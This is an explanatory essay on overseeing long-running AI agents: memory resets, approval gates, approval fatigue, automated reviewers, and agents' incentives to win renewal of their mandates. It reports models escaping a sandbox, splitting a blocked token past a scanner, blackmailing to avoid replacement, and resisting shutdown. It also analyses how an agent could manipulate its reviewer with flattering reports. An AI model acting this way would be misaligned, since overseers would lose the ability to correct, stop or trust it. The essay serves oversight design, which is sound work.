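The traces can also carry work from one agent to another. During an internal OpenAI test, a model working on a public contest to train a small language model quickly was told to post its results only on Slack. It found a way around its sandbox and posted them on GitHub, where the contest takes entries. OpenAI soon closed the entry, but other participants had already seen it. One was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which another company was evaluating on the same contest. It used the method in its own entry and credited the source. Resetting the first model would not have stopped the method from spreading. The contents were harmless, but a plan could spread the same way.

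A principal can block these routes by wiping the agent's files, cancelling its scheduled tasks and preventing outside messages. But a file that records progress can also record a plan. A designer can partly separate the two by letting the agent save only fixed fields, such as which logs it has checked, though the agent then cannot save a note explaining Monday's fault.

A reset can also destroy evidence. In another OpenAI case, a scanner blocked a model's attempt because it contained an access token. The model then split the token in two, disguised the pieces and reassembled them while the program ran. OpenAI concluded that each step can look acceptable even when the sequence does not, and built a monitor that reads the whole run and can pause it. If the harness had erased the context between these steps, a monitor reading only the latest session could have missed the connection.

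The agent's copy and the reviewer's copy therefore need separate expiry dates. The harness can clear the agent's context every night and still write a log that the agent can't read or alter. This works only if the agent can't retrieve the log through its ordinary search tools. The log also needs to record which stored entries the agent used for each action. Ding and colleagues point out that without this record, an auditor can inspect the memory's current contents but can't trace why the agent acted as it did.

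### Microsoft's cap on Bing Chat

In 2023, Microsoft tried a strict reset rule on its Bing chatbot. The chatbot, launched on 7 February, sometimes became hostile or emotional in long conversations. In a two-hour exchange, it told the *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose that it loved him and urged him to leave his wife. On 17 February, Microsoft limited users to five turns per conversation and fifty per day, counting a question and its answer as one turn. After the fifth turn, the user had to start a new topic with an empty context. Microsoft explained that very long sessions could confuse the model.

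A few days later, Microsoft raised the cap to six turns per session and sixty per day. By June it had reached thirty per session and three hundred per day, partly because many users wanted longer conversations. Microsoft was also making other changes, such as letting users choose the chatbot's tone, so it's unclear how much of any improvement came from the cap.

Even before the cap, one episode showed that a chatbot starting with an empty context can still learn about a user's past actions. Marvin von Hagen, a student in Munich, had published the chatbot's hidden instructions on Twitter. The chatbot had no memory of him, but when he later asked it about himself, it found his posts through a web search and described him as a threat.

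### Legal limits on storage

Under Article 5 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), organisations may keep personal data in identifiable form only as long as its purpose requires, with exceptions for archives, research and statistics. The article does not specify a period, so an organisation that runs an agent has to choose one and be able to justify it. The justification for the agent's notes may differ from that for the reviewer's log. The log probably contains the same names and messages, so it needs an expiry date too, late enough for an investigation to begin.

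Companies have chosen different periods. Under its 2025 consumer terms, Anthropic kept conversations for thirty days, or for five years if the user allowed it to train models on them. Google's Gemini app deleted a user's activity after eighteen months by default, with options of three or thirty-six months. OpenAI generally removed a deleted ChatGPT conversation from its systems within thirty days. These periods applied to the companies' records, and a memory feature could keep information for longer. In 2025, deleting a ChatGPT conversation did not delete the memories saved from it, so a user who wanted to remove the information had to delete both.

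## Human approval before scheduled or consequential actions

An approval gate holds an agent's action until a person allows it, so someone has to decide whether the action is a good idea. Deleting the agent's notes or restarting its session interrupts the agent without requiring that decision. The engineer in the running example wanted a gate before the release watcher withdraws the release from customers. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, found approval prompts in 15 of the 21 agent products they examined in April 2026.

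### What a gate consists of

The designer of an approval gate has to decide which actions need approval, what the approver sees, who the approver is and what happens if nobody answers. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a common way of choosing those actions. Software blocks anything a rule forbids, lets through anything a rule allows, and sends the rest to a person. The designer bases these rules on how easily someone could undo an action and how much damage it could do.

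A designer can combine several triggers, since each has gaps:

| Trigger | Action that would stop the release watcher | What the trigger would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Irreversibility | Deleting an old customer database | A harmful change that someone could undo but nobody notices |
| Money | Renting servers for more than $500 | Ten purchases of $450 |
| Outside contact | Emailing customers about a fault | Damage inside the company |
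| Time since the last review | Any code change once a day has passed without a person looking | Everything the agent does during that day |

An advantage of the time trigger is that the software doesn't need to judge the action. The watcher's repairs on Thursday may be as harmless as Monday's, but if the company decided on Wednesday to abandon the release, the engineer no longer wants them. Stopping the agent after a day gives her a chance to say so, much as having to renew the whole mandate would.

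An approval gate that stopped only irreversible actions would rarely interrupt anyone. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that 0.8% of nearly a million actions sampled from its business customers' software appeared irreversible. The figure is approximate because Claude judged each action individually, often without knowing what the surrounding system did. People also disagree about what counts as risky, so no setting of the gate will suit every approver. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) measured agreement between reviewers on 125 agent actions at 0.52, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement.

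The approver needs to see the action's effect, which the command alone may not reveal. If the watcher asks to run a setup script, the prompt shows a harmless-looking file name, but the consequences depend on the script's contents. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that 31 involved prompts that didn't show the effect on the files.

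The approver also needs the authority and the knowledge to decide. A colleague on night duty may have permission to withdraw the release without knowing why the engineer shipped it. The harness has to collect the approver's answer through a channel the agent can't write to. Otherwise the agent could approve its own action or treat a sentence in an email as approval.

### When nobody answers

Suppose that at 2 a.m. the watcher requests approval to withdraw the release, and the engineer is asleep. The harness can treat silence as a refusal or let the action go ahead after, say, an hour without an objection.

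The choice depends on the costs of the two possible mistakes. Let p be the chance that the engineer would want the action, D the cost of delaying an action she wants, and H the harm from an action she doesn't want. Letting the action go ahead is better on average only if

(1 − p) · H < p · D

If the approver would want 95 out of 100 such actions, acting without approval is justified only when an unwanted action would do less than 19 times the harm of delay. Restarting a log reader easily meets this condition. If withdrawing a sound release would cost $50,000 and leaving a faulty one up until morning would cost $1,000, the unwanted action would cost 50 times as much as the delay, so the watcher should wait. But if the fault were corrupting customers' data, waiting could do more harm. Whether an agent acts or waits by default should therefore depend on the action.

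The calculation assumes that p stays the same no matter when the agent asks. If silence counts as approval, an agent with an unwelcome request, or an attacker who has planted instructions for it, does better to ask while the approver is asleep. Treating silence as refusal removes that advantage but also stops necessary work. A pre-approved temporary measure can reduce the damage. For example, the watcher might pause new downloads, which the engineer can easily resume, while it waits for her to decide whether to withdraw the release.

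### Scheduled runs and standing approvals

A scheduled run usually starts with nobody watching, so when it reaches a step that needs human approval, it can wait, stop or rely on a standing approval. A standing approval is a saved approval that lets later actions of the same kind run without a new request.

According to Anthropic, when a scheduled task in the Claude desktop app runs on the user's own computer and needs permission, it stalls by default until the user opens its session and answers. A request at 2 a.m. can therefore delay a report expected at 9 a.m. The app also skips a task's next run while the previous one is still in progress, so one unanswered request may block several runs.

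To keep scheduled tasks from stalling at permission prompts, Anthropic advises users to run a new task once by hand and choose "always allow" at each prompt. Later runs skip most of the prompts, although some tools require approval every time. The user can review and revoke the stored approvals on the task's page. These approvals come from one supervised run, but the task may use them in circumstances the user hasn't seen. For instance, a task scheduled for 9 a.m. may start at 11 p.m. if the computer was asleep in the morning. Anthropic suggests writing a time check into the task's instructions, which works only if the agent follows it.

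Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *When Consent Outlives Context* that some widely used coding agents can keep a user's stored approvals after the task or session they were given for has ended.

An organisation could give each standing approval an end date, as it would a mandate. It could also separate preparing an action from carrying it out. At night, the watcher would write, test and queue a repair. In the morning, the engineer would approve that exact repair, and the harness would check that the code hadn't changed in the meantime. This delays the repair by a few hours but requires no standing approval for changes to live software.

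People can also write general rules in advance, but Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, found that these rules seldom settled whether an action should go ahead. In the experiment, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. One group approved or refused every action. Another decided only the cases a model referred to them. The last group set rules beforehand for spending, sending information, deleting and reading private data, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each.

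The people with rules chose "ask" 114 times out of 140. They blocked 40% of the actions that went beyond the request, compared with 60% in the group that decided everything and 54% in the group helped by a model. After Yan corrected for multiple comparisons, the difference between the rules group and the group helped by a model was not statistically reliable. Under rules, 148 actions that went beyond the request still went ahead, and a person approved 133 of them at the time. Choosing "ask" does not solve the problem for a scheduled run, because nobody is there to answer.

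Some of these approvals were probably sensible. Of the 34 people who decided every action, 30 let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight. The user hadn't requested the call but might well appreciate it, yet Yan's measure counts approving it as a failure to block. The experiment is therefore better evidence that people avoid committing themselves in advance than that they make bad decisions when asked.

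### Approval fatigue

Human approval protects only to the extent that the approver reads the request carefully. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of permission prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives 97%. These figures don't by themselves show carelessness, since most requests may deserve approval. Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, perhaps because they read plans more closely or because a plan gives them more to disagree with.

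In a controlled experiment, Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to work on coding tasks in a prepared environment, without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Once in each session, the experimenters replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if the tester approved it. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more prompts.

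The decline is consistent with approval fatigue, but the company doesn't say whether it assigned testers to long and short sessions at random. Those who reached fifty prompts may have been faster or less careful from the start. The testers were probably less vigilant than engineers protecting their employer's software, because none of their own code was at risk, though knowing that someone was evaluating them may have had the opposite effect. The exact percentage may not carry over to ordinary work, but the testers stopped only about one clearly dangerous command in seven, and approval prompts would be weak protection even if real users did several times better.

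Practitioners describe themselves as more careful than that. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. In the survey, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. Most reported looking harder at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, so they may stay most attentive to the requests that matter most. But time pressure reduces that attention, and one interviewee described skipping review altogether when a delivery was three hours away. Salerno and colleagues warn that software shouldn't treat repeated approvals as a settled preference, because they may only reflect fatigue.

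Many users switch off approval prompts. According to Anthropic, 62% of Claude Code users had at some point turned off permission checks or chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off. Of the 290 reports of file damage, 80 involved automatic approval. These reports don't show how often automatic approval leads to damage, because they cover only cases where something went wrong.

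This behaviour can be read more favourably. Anthropic found that newer users let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% among users with around 750 sessions. Over a similar range of experience, the share of turns in which users interrupted Claude rose from 5% to 9%. Anthropic concludes that experienced users move from approving each action to watching the work and stepping in. However, in its sample of reasons for interruptions, the most common were supplying missing information or corrections (32%) and stopping Claude when it was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). This is evidence that people were steering the work, but not that they were catching dangerous actions. Watching also requires someone to be present, so it doesn't work for the 2 a.m. run.

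Reducing the number of prompts may not restore attention either. Yan's participants with rules saw an average of 10.9 prompts, while those who decided everything saw 18. Yet the participants with rules approved 67% of the prompts about actions beyond the request, compared with 40% for the other group. The two groups didn't see identical sets of prompts, and Yan didn't establish the cause, but the result doesn't fit the simple idea that people answer better when asked less often.

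### Automated reviewers

In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tested five commercial agents in May and June 2026. They found that users often had to choose between frequent prompts and an automated reviewer whose decisions users could barely see or control. ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode asked for approval of every action that a permission setting covered, and the researchers found no way to approve actions in advance. Its agent mode, which operates a remote browser, had no permission settings for the browser.

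Claude Code's auto mode is an example of automated review. The agent can read files and edit those within the project without review. Most other actions go to a classifier, a separate model that decides whether the action is dangerous and whether the user authorised it. The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or the contents of files and web pages. This makes it harder for the agent, or for text planted by an attacker, to persuade the classifier to approve an action. A quick check flags suspicious actions, and a slower one reconsiders them.

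In Anthropic's test on 10,000 ordinary actions by its staff, the quick check flagged 8.5% and the full process blocked 0.4%. The classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone too far. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classified it as approved by the user. For example, a user who asks the agent to tidy up a proposed change hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Because the sample has only 52 cases, the true miss rate could be considerably higher or lower.

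In the experiment with paid testers, the classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. The testers refused only six that it allowed, so requiring approval from both would have raised the share blocked to 89.6%. The software developer Simon Willison accepts that constant prompts don't produce safe behaviour, but he points out that 11% of the dangerous commands would still have gone through. Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans from 14 August 2026, and in October announced the same change for most Claude apps. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

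Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode, possibly based on the work they were doing.

Wang, Li and Tian argued in the spring that people were indispensable because a user's instructions are imprecise and only the user knows some of the relevant context. None of the 21 products they studied relied on a model to check actions against the user's request. Auto mode has since come close to that, but their argument about imprecise instructions still applies, and the classifier's mistakes about consent illustrate the problem.

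An automated reviewer also can't supply a fresh decision from the principal. It can judge whether Thursday's repair fits Monday's instruction, but not whether the engineer has changed her mind since. After a block in Claude Code, Claude may ask her directly for permission. After three blocked actions in a row, or twenty in a session, the program goes back to manual approval. If it reaches that limit while running without an interface, it ends the run because there is nobody to ask.

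### Approving steps without approving the outcome

An attentive approver can approve every step of a plan she would have refused as a whole. OpenAI reported this problem in July 2026 when it described its internal use of a model built to work for very long periods. Earlier models had usually stopped at a restriction and returned to the user, but this one often kept looking for a way around it. In the case of the blocked access token, each step could look acceptable, but nobody would have approved the whole sequence. OpenAI observed that a persistent model can learn what an approval system doesn't check.

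OpenAI paused internal access to the model. Before restoring it to a limited group, the company turned the failures into tests, trained the model further, and gave users a better view of what the model had done during a session. It also added the monitor that reads the whole run. The monitor looks for signs that the model is getting around a user's restriction or a safety boundary, then pauses the session and alerts the user, who can let the work continue if it was a false alarm. The pause depends on the direction of the run, whatever type of action comes next.

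The evidence that the monitor works is thin. OpenAI took a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved and replayed them with the new safeguards in place. It reported that the safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour and missed only low-severity cases, but it gave no figures. The model may not misbehave the same way on each replay, which makes the comparison less precise. The first version of the monitor was deliberately cautious, and OpenAI has since been trying to reduce unnecessary pauses.

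When an agent pauses for approval, a person must work out what it has been doing before making a decision. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tests how to present that history. In the main example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Text planted in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoices into a report, which it then asks to send. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file name looks ordinary, so the request seems fine to anyone who doesn't know how the agent made the file.

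Eighty volunteers each judged twelve requests, half of which broke the user's instructions. Each person used one of four screens:

| What the approver saw | Forbidden requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact file, recipient and other details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
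| The details, the user's instructions and a full log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with a statement of the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from showing approvers the exact details, the instructions and the history. Stating the combined effect, for example that the attachment contains data from the raw invoices, may have helped further, but with only twenty people per screen, the difference from the plain log could be chance. When violations depended on several linked steps, approvers wrongly approved 7 of 30 on each of the two fullest screens. The better screens also took about twice as long as the short description, which would matter to someone answering dozens of prompts a day. Half the requests in the study were bad, and approvers are likely to become less attentive where bad requests are rare.

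The statement of combined effect depends on software that traces where each file's contents came from. Hossain and colleagues also used this software as an automatic gate on two small models under attack. Without it, the models carried out 52 and 58 forbidden actions in 120 runs each, and with it 6 and 7. Each model completed four fewer legitimate tasks with the gate. The gate blocked any action it couldn't trace, so when the records were incomplete, only 76.7% of legitimate tasks finished. They suggest sending such cases to a person and pointing out the missing evidence. For an agent that runs all week, the record of Monday's work must therefore last until Friday, even if the agent's own notes have expired.

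### The EU's requirement for human oversight

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants or assesses people's creditworthiness. The release watcher would probably not count as high-risk. Providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use, with measures that suit each system's risks, autonomy and context. As far as is appropriate, the overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, guard against relying on it too much, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it safely.

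The article doesn't generally require a person to approve every action. It comes closest for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, where two people must usually confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. Anthropic argues against requiring approval of every action, saying such rules create friction without necessarily making anyone safer, and wants regulators to ask whether people can monitor and intervene. As an AI company, it has an interest in that conclusion, but the low refusal rates in its experiment support it. Those rates also suggest that a provider couldn't show effective oversight just by having an approval button.

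Article 14 was due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. An amending law, which the National Law Review reported in July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover.

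## Whether agents come to aim at the renewal decision

Suppose the company extends the release watcher's mandate one week at a time. Every Friday, the engineer decides whether it may continue, based on what she believes about its work. Much of what she believes comes from the watcher itself, through its weekly report and how it handled her questions. The watcher can't continue without her approval, so it may have reason to work towards getting it.

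That conclusion rests on five claims:

1. The agent values results that come after its current term.
2. By its own standard, those results will be better if it continues than if it stops or another agent replaces it.
3. The renewal depends on what the reviewer believes.
4. The agent can change those beliefs at a cost below what the renewal is worth to it.
5. The agent recognises all this and acts on it.

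Even if all five are true, the result may be harmless. Repairing faults well and reporting them accurately also changes the engineer's beliefs, which is the point of reviewing the work. The danger is that the watcher has easier ways to win renewal. It could repair only the faults she will notice, leave its own mistake out of the report, or write repairs that nobody else can maintain.

An agent can value later results without having a hidden long-term goal. If the engineer tells the watcher to keep the software healthy until further notice, its job includes dealing with next month's faults. Even if Rohin Shah is right that training teaches models to care about results only within a week or a month, a model that looks a month ahead would still care about results beyond its current weekly term.

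How much the agent gains from renewal depends on what would happen if it were not renewed. If it expects a replacement to do nine-tenths as well, it loses only a tenth of the value of later terms if the engineer replaces it. An agent that cares about the software therefore has little reason to lobby for renewal if it trusts its successor, but much more if it expects the successor to pursue a different aim.

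### What a renewal is worth

Suppose each term is worth 1 to the agent and the engineer renews nine times out of ten. The formula for an agent that may or may not continue, r/(1 − p), gives a renewal a value of 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 terms. An action that raises the chance of a single renewal from 0.90 to 0.95 is then worth 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 of a term. A watcher on weekly terms would gain by giving up anything less than three and a half days of work to take that action.

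A final date reduces this sharply. If at most four further terms are possible, a renewal is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ ≈ 3.44 terms, and the same action is worth about 0.17 of a term, or 29 hours. If no renewal is possible, the action is worth nothing.

Influence can also last beyond one decision. Suppose the watcher wins the engineer's trust, so that every later renewal also has a 0.95 chance of approval. If there is no final date, then before Friday's decision the watcher can expect 19 future terms instead of 9.

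| Further terms possible | Value of being renewed | Gain from raising one renewal chance by 0.05 | Gain from raising every renewal chance by 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One | 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Four | 3.44 | 0.17 | 0.43 |
| Twelve | 7.18 | 0.36 | 2.28 |
| Unlimited | 10 | 0.50 | 10 |

With unlimited renewals, a lasting habit of approval is worth twenty times as much to the agent as a better chance of approval at one weekly renewal. Reviewers can also fall into that habit without the agent's influence. If an engineer approved weekly renewals as often as Claude Code users accept permission prompts (93%), a mandate would last about 14 weeks on average. At 99%, it would last 100 weeks, nearly two years.

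An agent's average run is the length of its term divided by the chance that the reviewer refuses renewal. An agent reviewed daily and approved 99% of the time therefore runs for 100 days on average, while one reviewed weekly and approved 90% of the time runs for 70. Shortening the term can lengthen the agent's run if it makes the reviewer less attentive.

These sums give a term next year the same weight as one next week. An agent that values each term half as much as the one before would value a renewal at only 1/(1 − 0.45), or about 1.8 terms. When renewal is routine, every agent can expect a long run, but only an agent that plans far ahead has much reason to protect that run.

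### Influence on the person who decides

In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt (2023) model a shutdown decision as a chain of causes. An AI acts, a person decides whether to ask it to stop, the AI decides whether to obey, and the outcome leaves the person better or worse off. The AI's first action can affect whether the person asks it to stop. Their example is a chatbot trained to prolong conversations, which might steer a user away from ending one. In the watcher's case, the first action is everything it does and reports during the week, and the request to stop is the engineer's refusal on Friday.

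Carey and Everitt set three conditions for control. The AI must be obedient, meaning that it and any helpers stop when asked. It must ensure that the person is vigilant, so that she asks it to stop whenever her information suggests that stopping would be better for her. It must also be cautious, meaning that she can stop it at any time without coming to harm. They prove that an AI meeting all three conditions will, on average, leave the person no worse off than she would be under a neutral baseline.

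Without the requirement of caution, an AI would be allowed to make itself so indispensable that no sensible person would ask it to stop, as long as it obeyed every request and never misled anyone. A watcher that makes repairs only it can maintain would be indispensable in this way.

The conditions still allow some manipulation. Carey and Everitt give the example of an AI that cures cancer but also manipulates people into giving it more computing power. Their definition permits this if the overall benefit is positive. Renewal can also change an agent's permissions, so an agent could meet all three conditions and still talk the engineer into widening them.

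A lapsing mandate stops an agent that people have forgotten, but it also gives the agent more reason to persuade the reviewer. An agent that keeps running until someone shuts it down gains by avoiding notice, whereas one that stops unless its mandate is renewed gains by getting the reviewer's attention and approval.

Some designers have tried to make an AI indifferent to the person's decision. With utility indifference, the AI receives a compensating reward if she asks it to stop, so it plans its work as though she never will. Carey and Everitt point out that such an AI may create helpers that don't stop when she asks. Causal indifference avoids this by having the AI prepare for both decisions while treating them as beyond its influence. However, this gives the AI no reason to keep the person properly informed. A watcher built this way wouldn't flatter the engineer to get renewed, but it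 might not tell her about its own mistake.

### The off-switch game and the price of patience

In some circumstances an agent would have reason to leave the renewal decision to the reviewer. In the off-switch game, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues analysed in 2017, an AI tries to serve a person whose wishes it doesn't fully know. If she tries to switch it off, it learns that its plan was probably a bad one, so it does better to let her decide.

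*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how a programming error can undo this result. CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the approach behind the game. In the paper's example, an AI chooses between a safe action worth 1 to the person and a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50, depending on what she values. There is a 10% chance that a sign error makes the AI count the −50 as +54. In 5% of cases, the AI therefore takes the action worth −50 whatever she tells it. Her average loss from this is 2.5, which is more than she can gain in all the other cases together.

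Adding an off-switch doesn't help, because the faulty AI ignores it. If the switch always works, the person can ask for the safe action, switch the AI off if it disobeys, and expect to gain 0.9. But if the AI can get around the switch, the person expects a loss again. An expiring mandate resembles the switch that always works, and persuading the engineer to renew the mandate is one way around it.

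*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) makes a similar point with a simpler game. The AI can ignore a request to stop and lose nothing, or unplug the switch at some loss. Its best choice is to ignore the request. If its designers make requests impossible to ignore, its best choice is to unplug the switch, provided that it loses less by doing so than it gains by finishing the task.

The more patient an agent is, the more it will give up now to avoid being shut down later. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, describes an agent whose goal is to discover facts. A useful agent should be willing to give up 50 facts today to discover 101 tomorrow. Thornley proves that such an agent will also give up those 50 facts to prevent a shutdown tomorrow, if its preferences are complete and consistent and it is indifferent between shutting down and running without finding anything. By the same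 reasoning, a watcher that would spend Thursday writing tests to save two days' work next week would also spend Thursday securing next week's renewal.

Developers could train agents to be less patient, but Thornley notes that this makes them less useful. He asks whether people can make the button so hard to manipulate that a useful agent would not find manipulating it worthwhile. That looks harder to do for a renewal than for a button, because the watcher has to write its weekly report anyway, and a flattering report takes no more effort than an honest one.

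Thornley's proof assumes that the agent doesn't object to manipulation in itself, an assumption that *Revisiting the shutdown problem* also lists. Developers could try to train an aversion to manipulation, but Thornley worries that the agent might learn to avoid only the methods they penalised. For example, an agent that has learned not to lie in its reports could still manipulate people by choosing which true facts to include.

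### Agents with no stake in how long they run

Thornley's own proposal, in a post also titled *The Shutdown Problem*, is to train agents that have no preference between runs of different lengths. Making a long run more rewarding shouldn't lead the agent to prefer it to a short one, just as someone undecided between becoming an accountant and becoming a clown might still be undecided if the clown's salary rose slightly. The agent can still prefer one run to another of the same length, which allows it to do useful work.

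Suppose an agent gets a reward of 1 now if it leaves a shutdown button alone, or nothing now if it blocks the button. If it is still running at the next step, it gets 2 more. It has a 10% chance of reaching that step if it leaves the button alone and a 90% chance if it blocks it. An ordinary agent blocks the button, because its expected reward is then 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 instead of 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 1.2. Thornley's agent compares the actions separately for each length of run. It leaves the button alone, because doing so gives it 1 instead of 0 on a short run and 3 instead of 2 on a long one.

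Thornley proposes training such an agent by reducing its reward when it repeatedly chooses runs of the same length, so that it learns to vary its choice at random. He reports promising tests on simple agents. Hudson objects that an agent reasoning this way can give too much weight to very unlikely outcomes. For instance, the watcher might still be drawn to an action that would almost certainly get it shut down, because of what it could achieve in the rare case where it kept running.

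Hudson proposes to change the agent's reward instead. At each step, the agent receives the value it would expect from its action if it could reject shutdowns and goal changes without losing any reward, plus a small bonus for accepting them. It then has no reason to give up reward to protect itself from them. Hudson proves that the agent performs its task as well as before when nobody tries to change or stop it, and shows the method working in two small simulated worlds. He says that the original goal must make the agent keep people informed and ensure that they can stop it safely, because the method doesn't do so by itself.

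Under either proposal, the watcher would plan next week's work without trying to affect whether next week's renewal came. It would keep its long planning horizon, which a shutdown timer is meant to shorten. But both proposals rely on the agent having to give something up to influence the decision. Thornley wants people to ensure that preventing shutdown always requires at least a small sacrifice from the agent, and Hudson acknowledges that his method doesn't strictly discourage ways of avoiding shutdown that require none. The watcher can word its weekly report however it likes without giving anything up, so neither method gives it a reason to choose the honest version.

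### Tenure as a reward

In the preprint *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, Su (November 2026) proposes deliberately making continued operation valuable to agents. The proposal is for personal assistants that keep the same mailbox, memory and permissions for months. A software layer called PAIR would record how long an agent has served, review its results and use the record to set its computing budget and authority. At the lowest level of authority, an agent could only read files. Higher levels would let it send messages and run code, and the highest would let it spend money with a person's approval each time. Part of its budget would become available only after it had served long enough.

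The case for this comes from a model in which the principal can't observe the agent's effort. Suppose a careless agent succeeds at 50% of its tasks, at a cost to itself of 0.05 each, while a careful one succeeds at 70%, at a cost of 0.20 each. The agent receives a bonus of 1 for each success that a check confirms. If checks cover half of the tasks, the agent earns 0.20 per task by being careless and 0.15 by being careful. It will then take care only if it stands to lose later bonuses and weights the next period at least 25% as heavily as the present one. If checks cover three-quarters of the tasks, it earns 0.325 per task either way, and the prospect of continuing is no longer needed to make care worthwhile.

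Long service can therefore substitute for checking, and an agent with no further service ahead is harder to motivate when checks are weak. Su's proof simplifies the choice by assuming that careless agents always lose their bonuses and careful ones always keep them, although even careful agents sometimes fail in the model.

Su concedes that an agent with something to gain from staying in operation also has something to lose when its principal stops it, and that a capable agent could learn to protect its position. He offers four safeguards:

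- New agents have little authority, which limits the damage from early mistakes.
- Several independent checks replace the agent's own account of its success.
- The principal can reset the agent's record at any time without negotiating with it.
- Payment depends on verified results and never on what the agent reports about its internal state.

He adds that designers should separately build acceptance of correction into the agent's objective.

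The checks reduce what an agent gains from false claims, but the other safeguards leave part of the problem unsolved. A reset takes little effort from the principal, but a long-serving agent has reason to prevent it. Because authority grows with a good record, the agents with the most to lose from a reset will tend to have the most power to resist it.

Su's experiments give little reason to accept this risk. In a simulation of 3,000 tasks per run, PAIR earned a return of 16.67 on the resources it used, compared with 7.09 for an agent with fixed settings. Removing tenure cut PAIR's return by only 0.1%, while removing the part that matched each task to a suitable model and budget cut it by 79%. Su explains that the simulation's checks and bonuses were already strong enough to motivate the agent, and he didn't run a version in which they weren't. The simulation also couldn't show whether tenure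 encourages deception, because its formula for the agent's false claims didn't include tenure.

He also tested two real language models on 60 short tasks with answers that software could check. Some prompts said that the model's bonus and "continued employment" depended on demonstrating success. With the model and budget held fixed, the models succeeded on 86.7% of tasks under this prompt and 90.0% under a neutral one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In one of the 60 runs under the employment prompt, the model falsely claimed success, which never happened under the neutral prompt. But each task was a single exchange, so the models had no later term to protect and no reviewer to win over. The result shows only that the threat didn't improve their work or make them noticeably less honest.

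### Models facing replacement or shutdown

Other experiments gave models a chance to resist being replaced. Hudson cites *Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch et al., 2025), an Anthropic study in which models managing a fictional company's email learned that an executive planned to replace them and that he was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed him in 96% of runs. The experimenters had deliberately left few other ways to avoid replacement. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed him in 55% of the runs where it stated that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those where it stated that it was a test.

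Another objection to the shutdown experiments is that their instructions were ambiguous. Rajamanoharan and Nanda, of Google DeepMind, reported in 2025 that resistance in an early version of the experiment disappeared once they told models plainly that shutdown took priority over the task. In the larger experiment by Schlatter and colleagues, a similar instruction nearly eliminated resistance in OpenAI's models but not in Grok 4. Much of the resistance may therefore come from models putting their assigned task first. Still, it matters little to a reviewer whether an agent hides a mistake to finish its task or to survive.

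*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) measured models' resistance to upgrades that would replace them. Calling the successor a competitor raised the bias by 5 percentage points, while calling it a finetuned version of the current model lowered it by 8.7 points, or by 16.5 points in models that reason at length before answering. Some bias remained even when the prompt told the model to accept replacement. The paper describes this as a robust objective that competes with safety instructions, but because the bias changes with the successor's label, it could also come from associations the models learned from text.

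Models may also differ in what they count as their own continuation. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) gave versions of five models different accounts of what they are and asked whether they would approve copying a deployment. The original models approved copying their own deployment 15% of the time and an unrelated one 0% of the time. Although no version was trained to have a goal of replicating, those that identified with something many copies can share, such as their parameters or lineage, became more inclined to copy themselves, while those that identified with a single running instance did not.

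These results bear on the claim that an agent would rather continue than be replaced by another. They suggest that a model may resist less if it sees its successor as a version of itself. None of the experiments had a model work through several terms under the same reviewer, so they don't show how often agents shape their reports to win renewal.

### People who want another term

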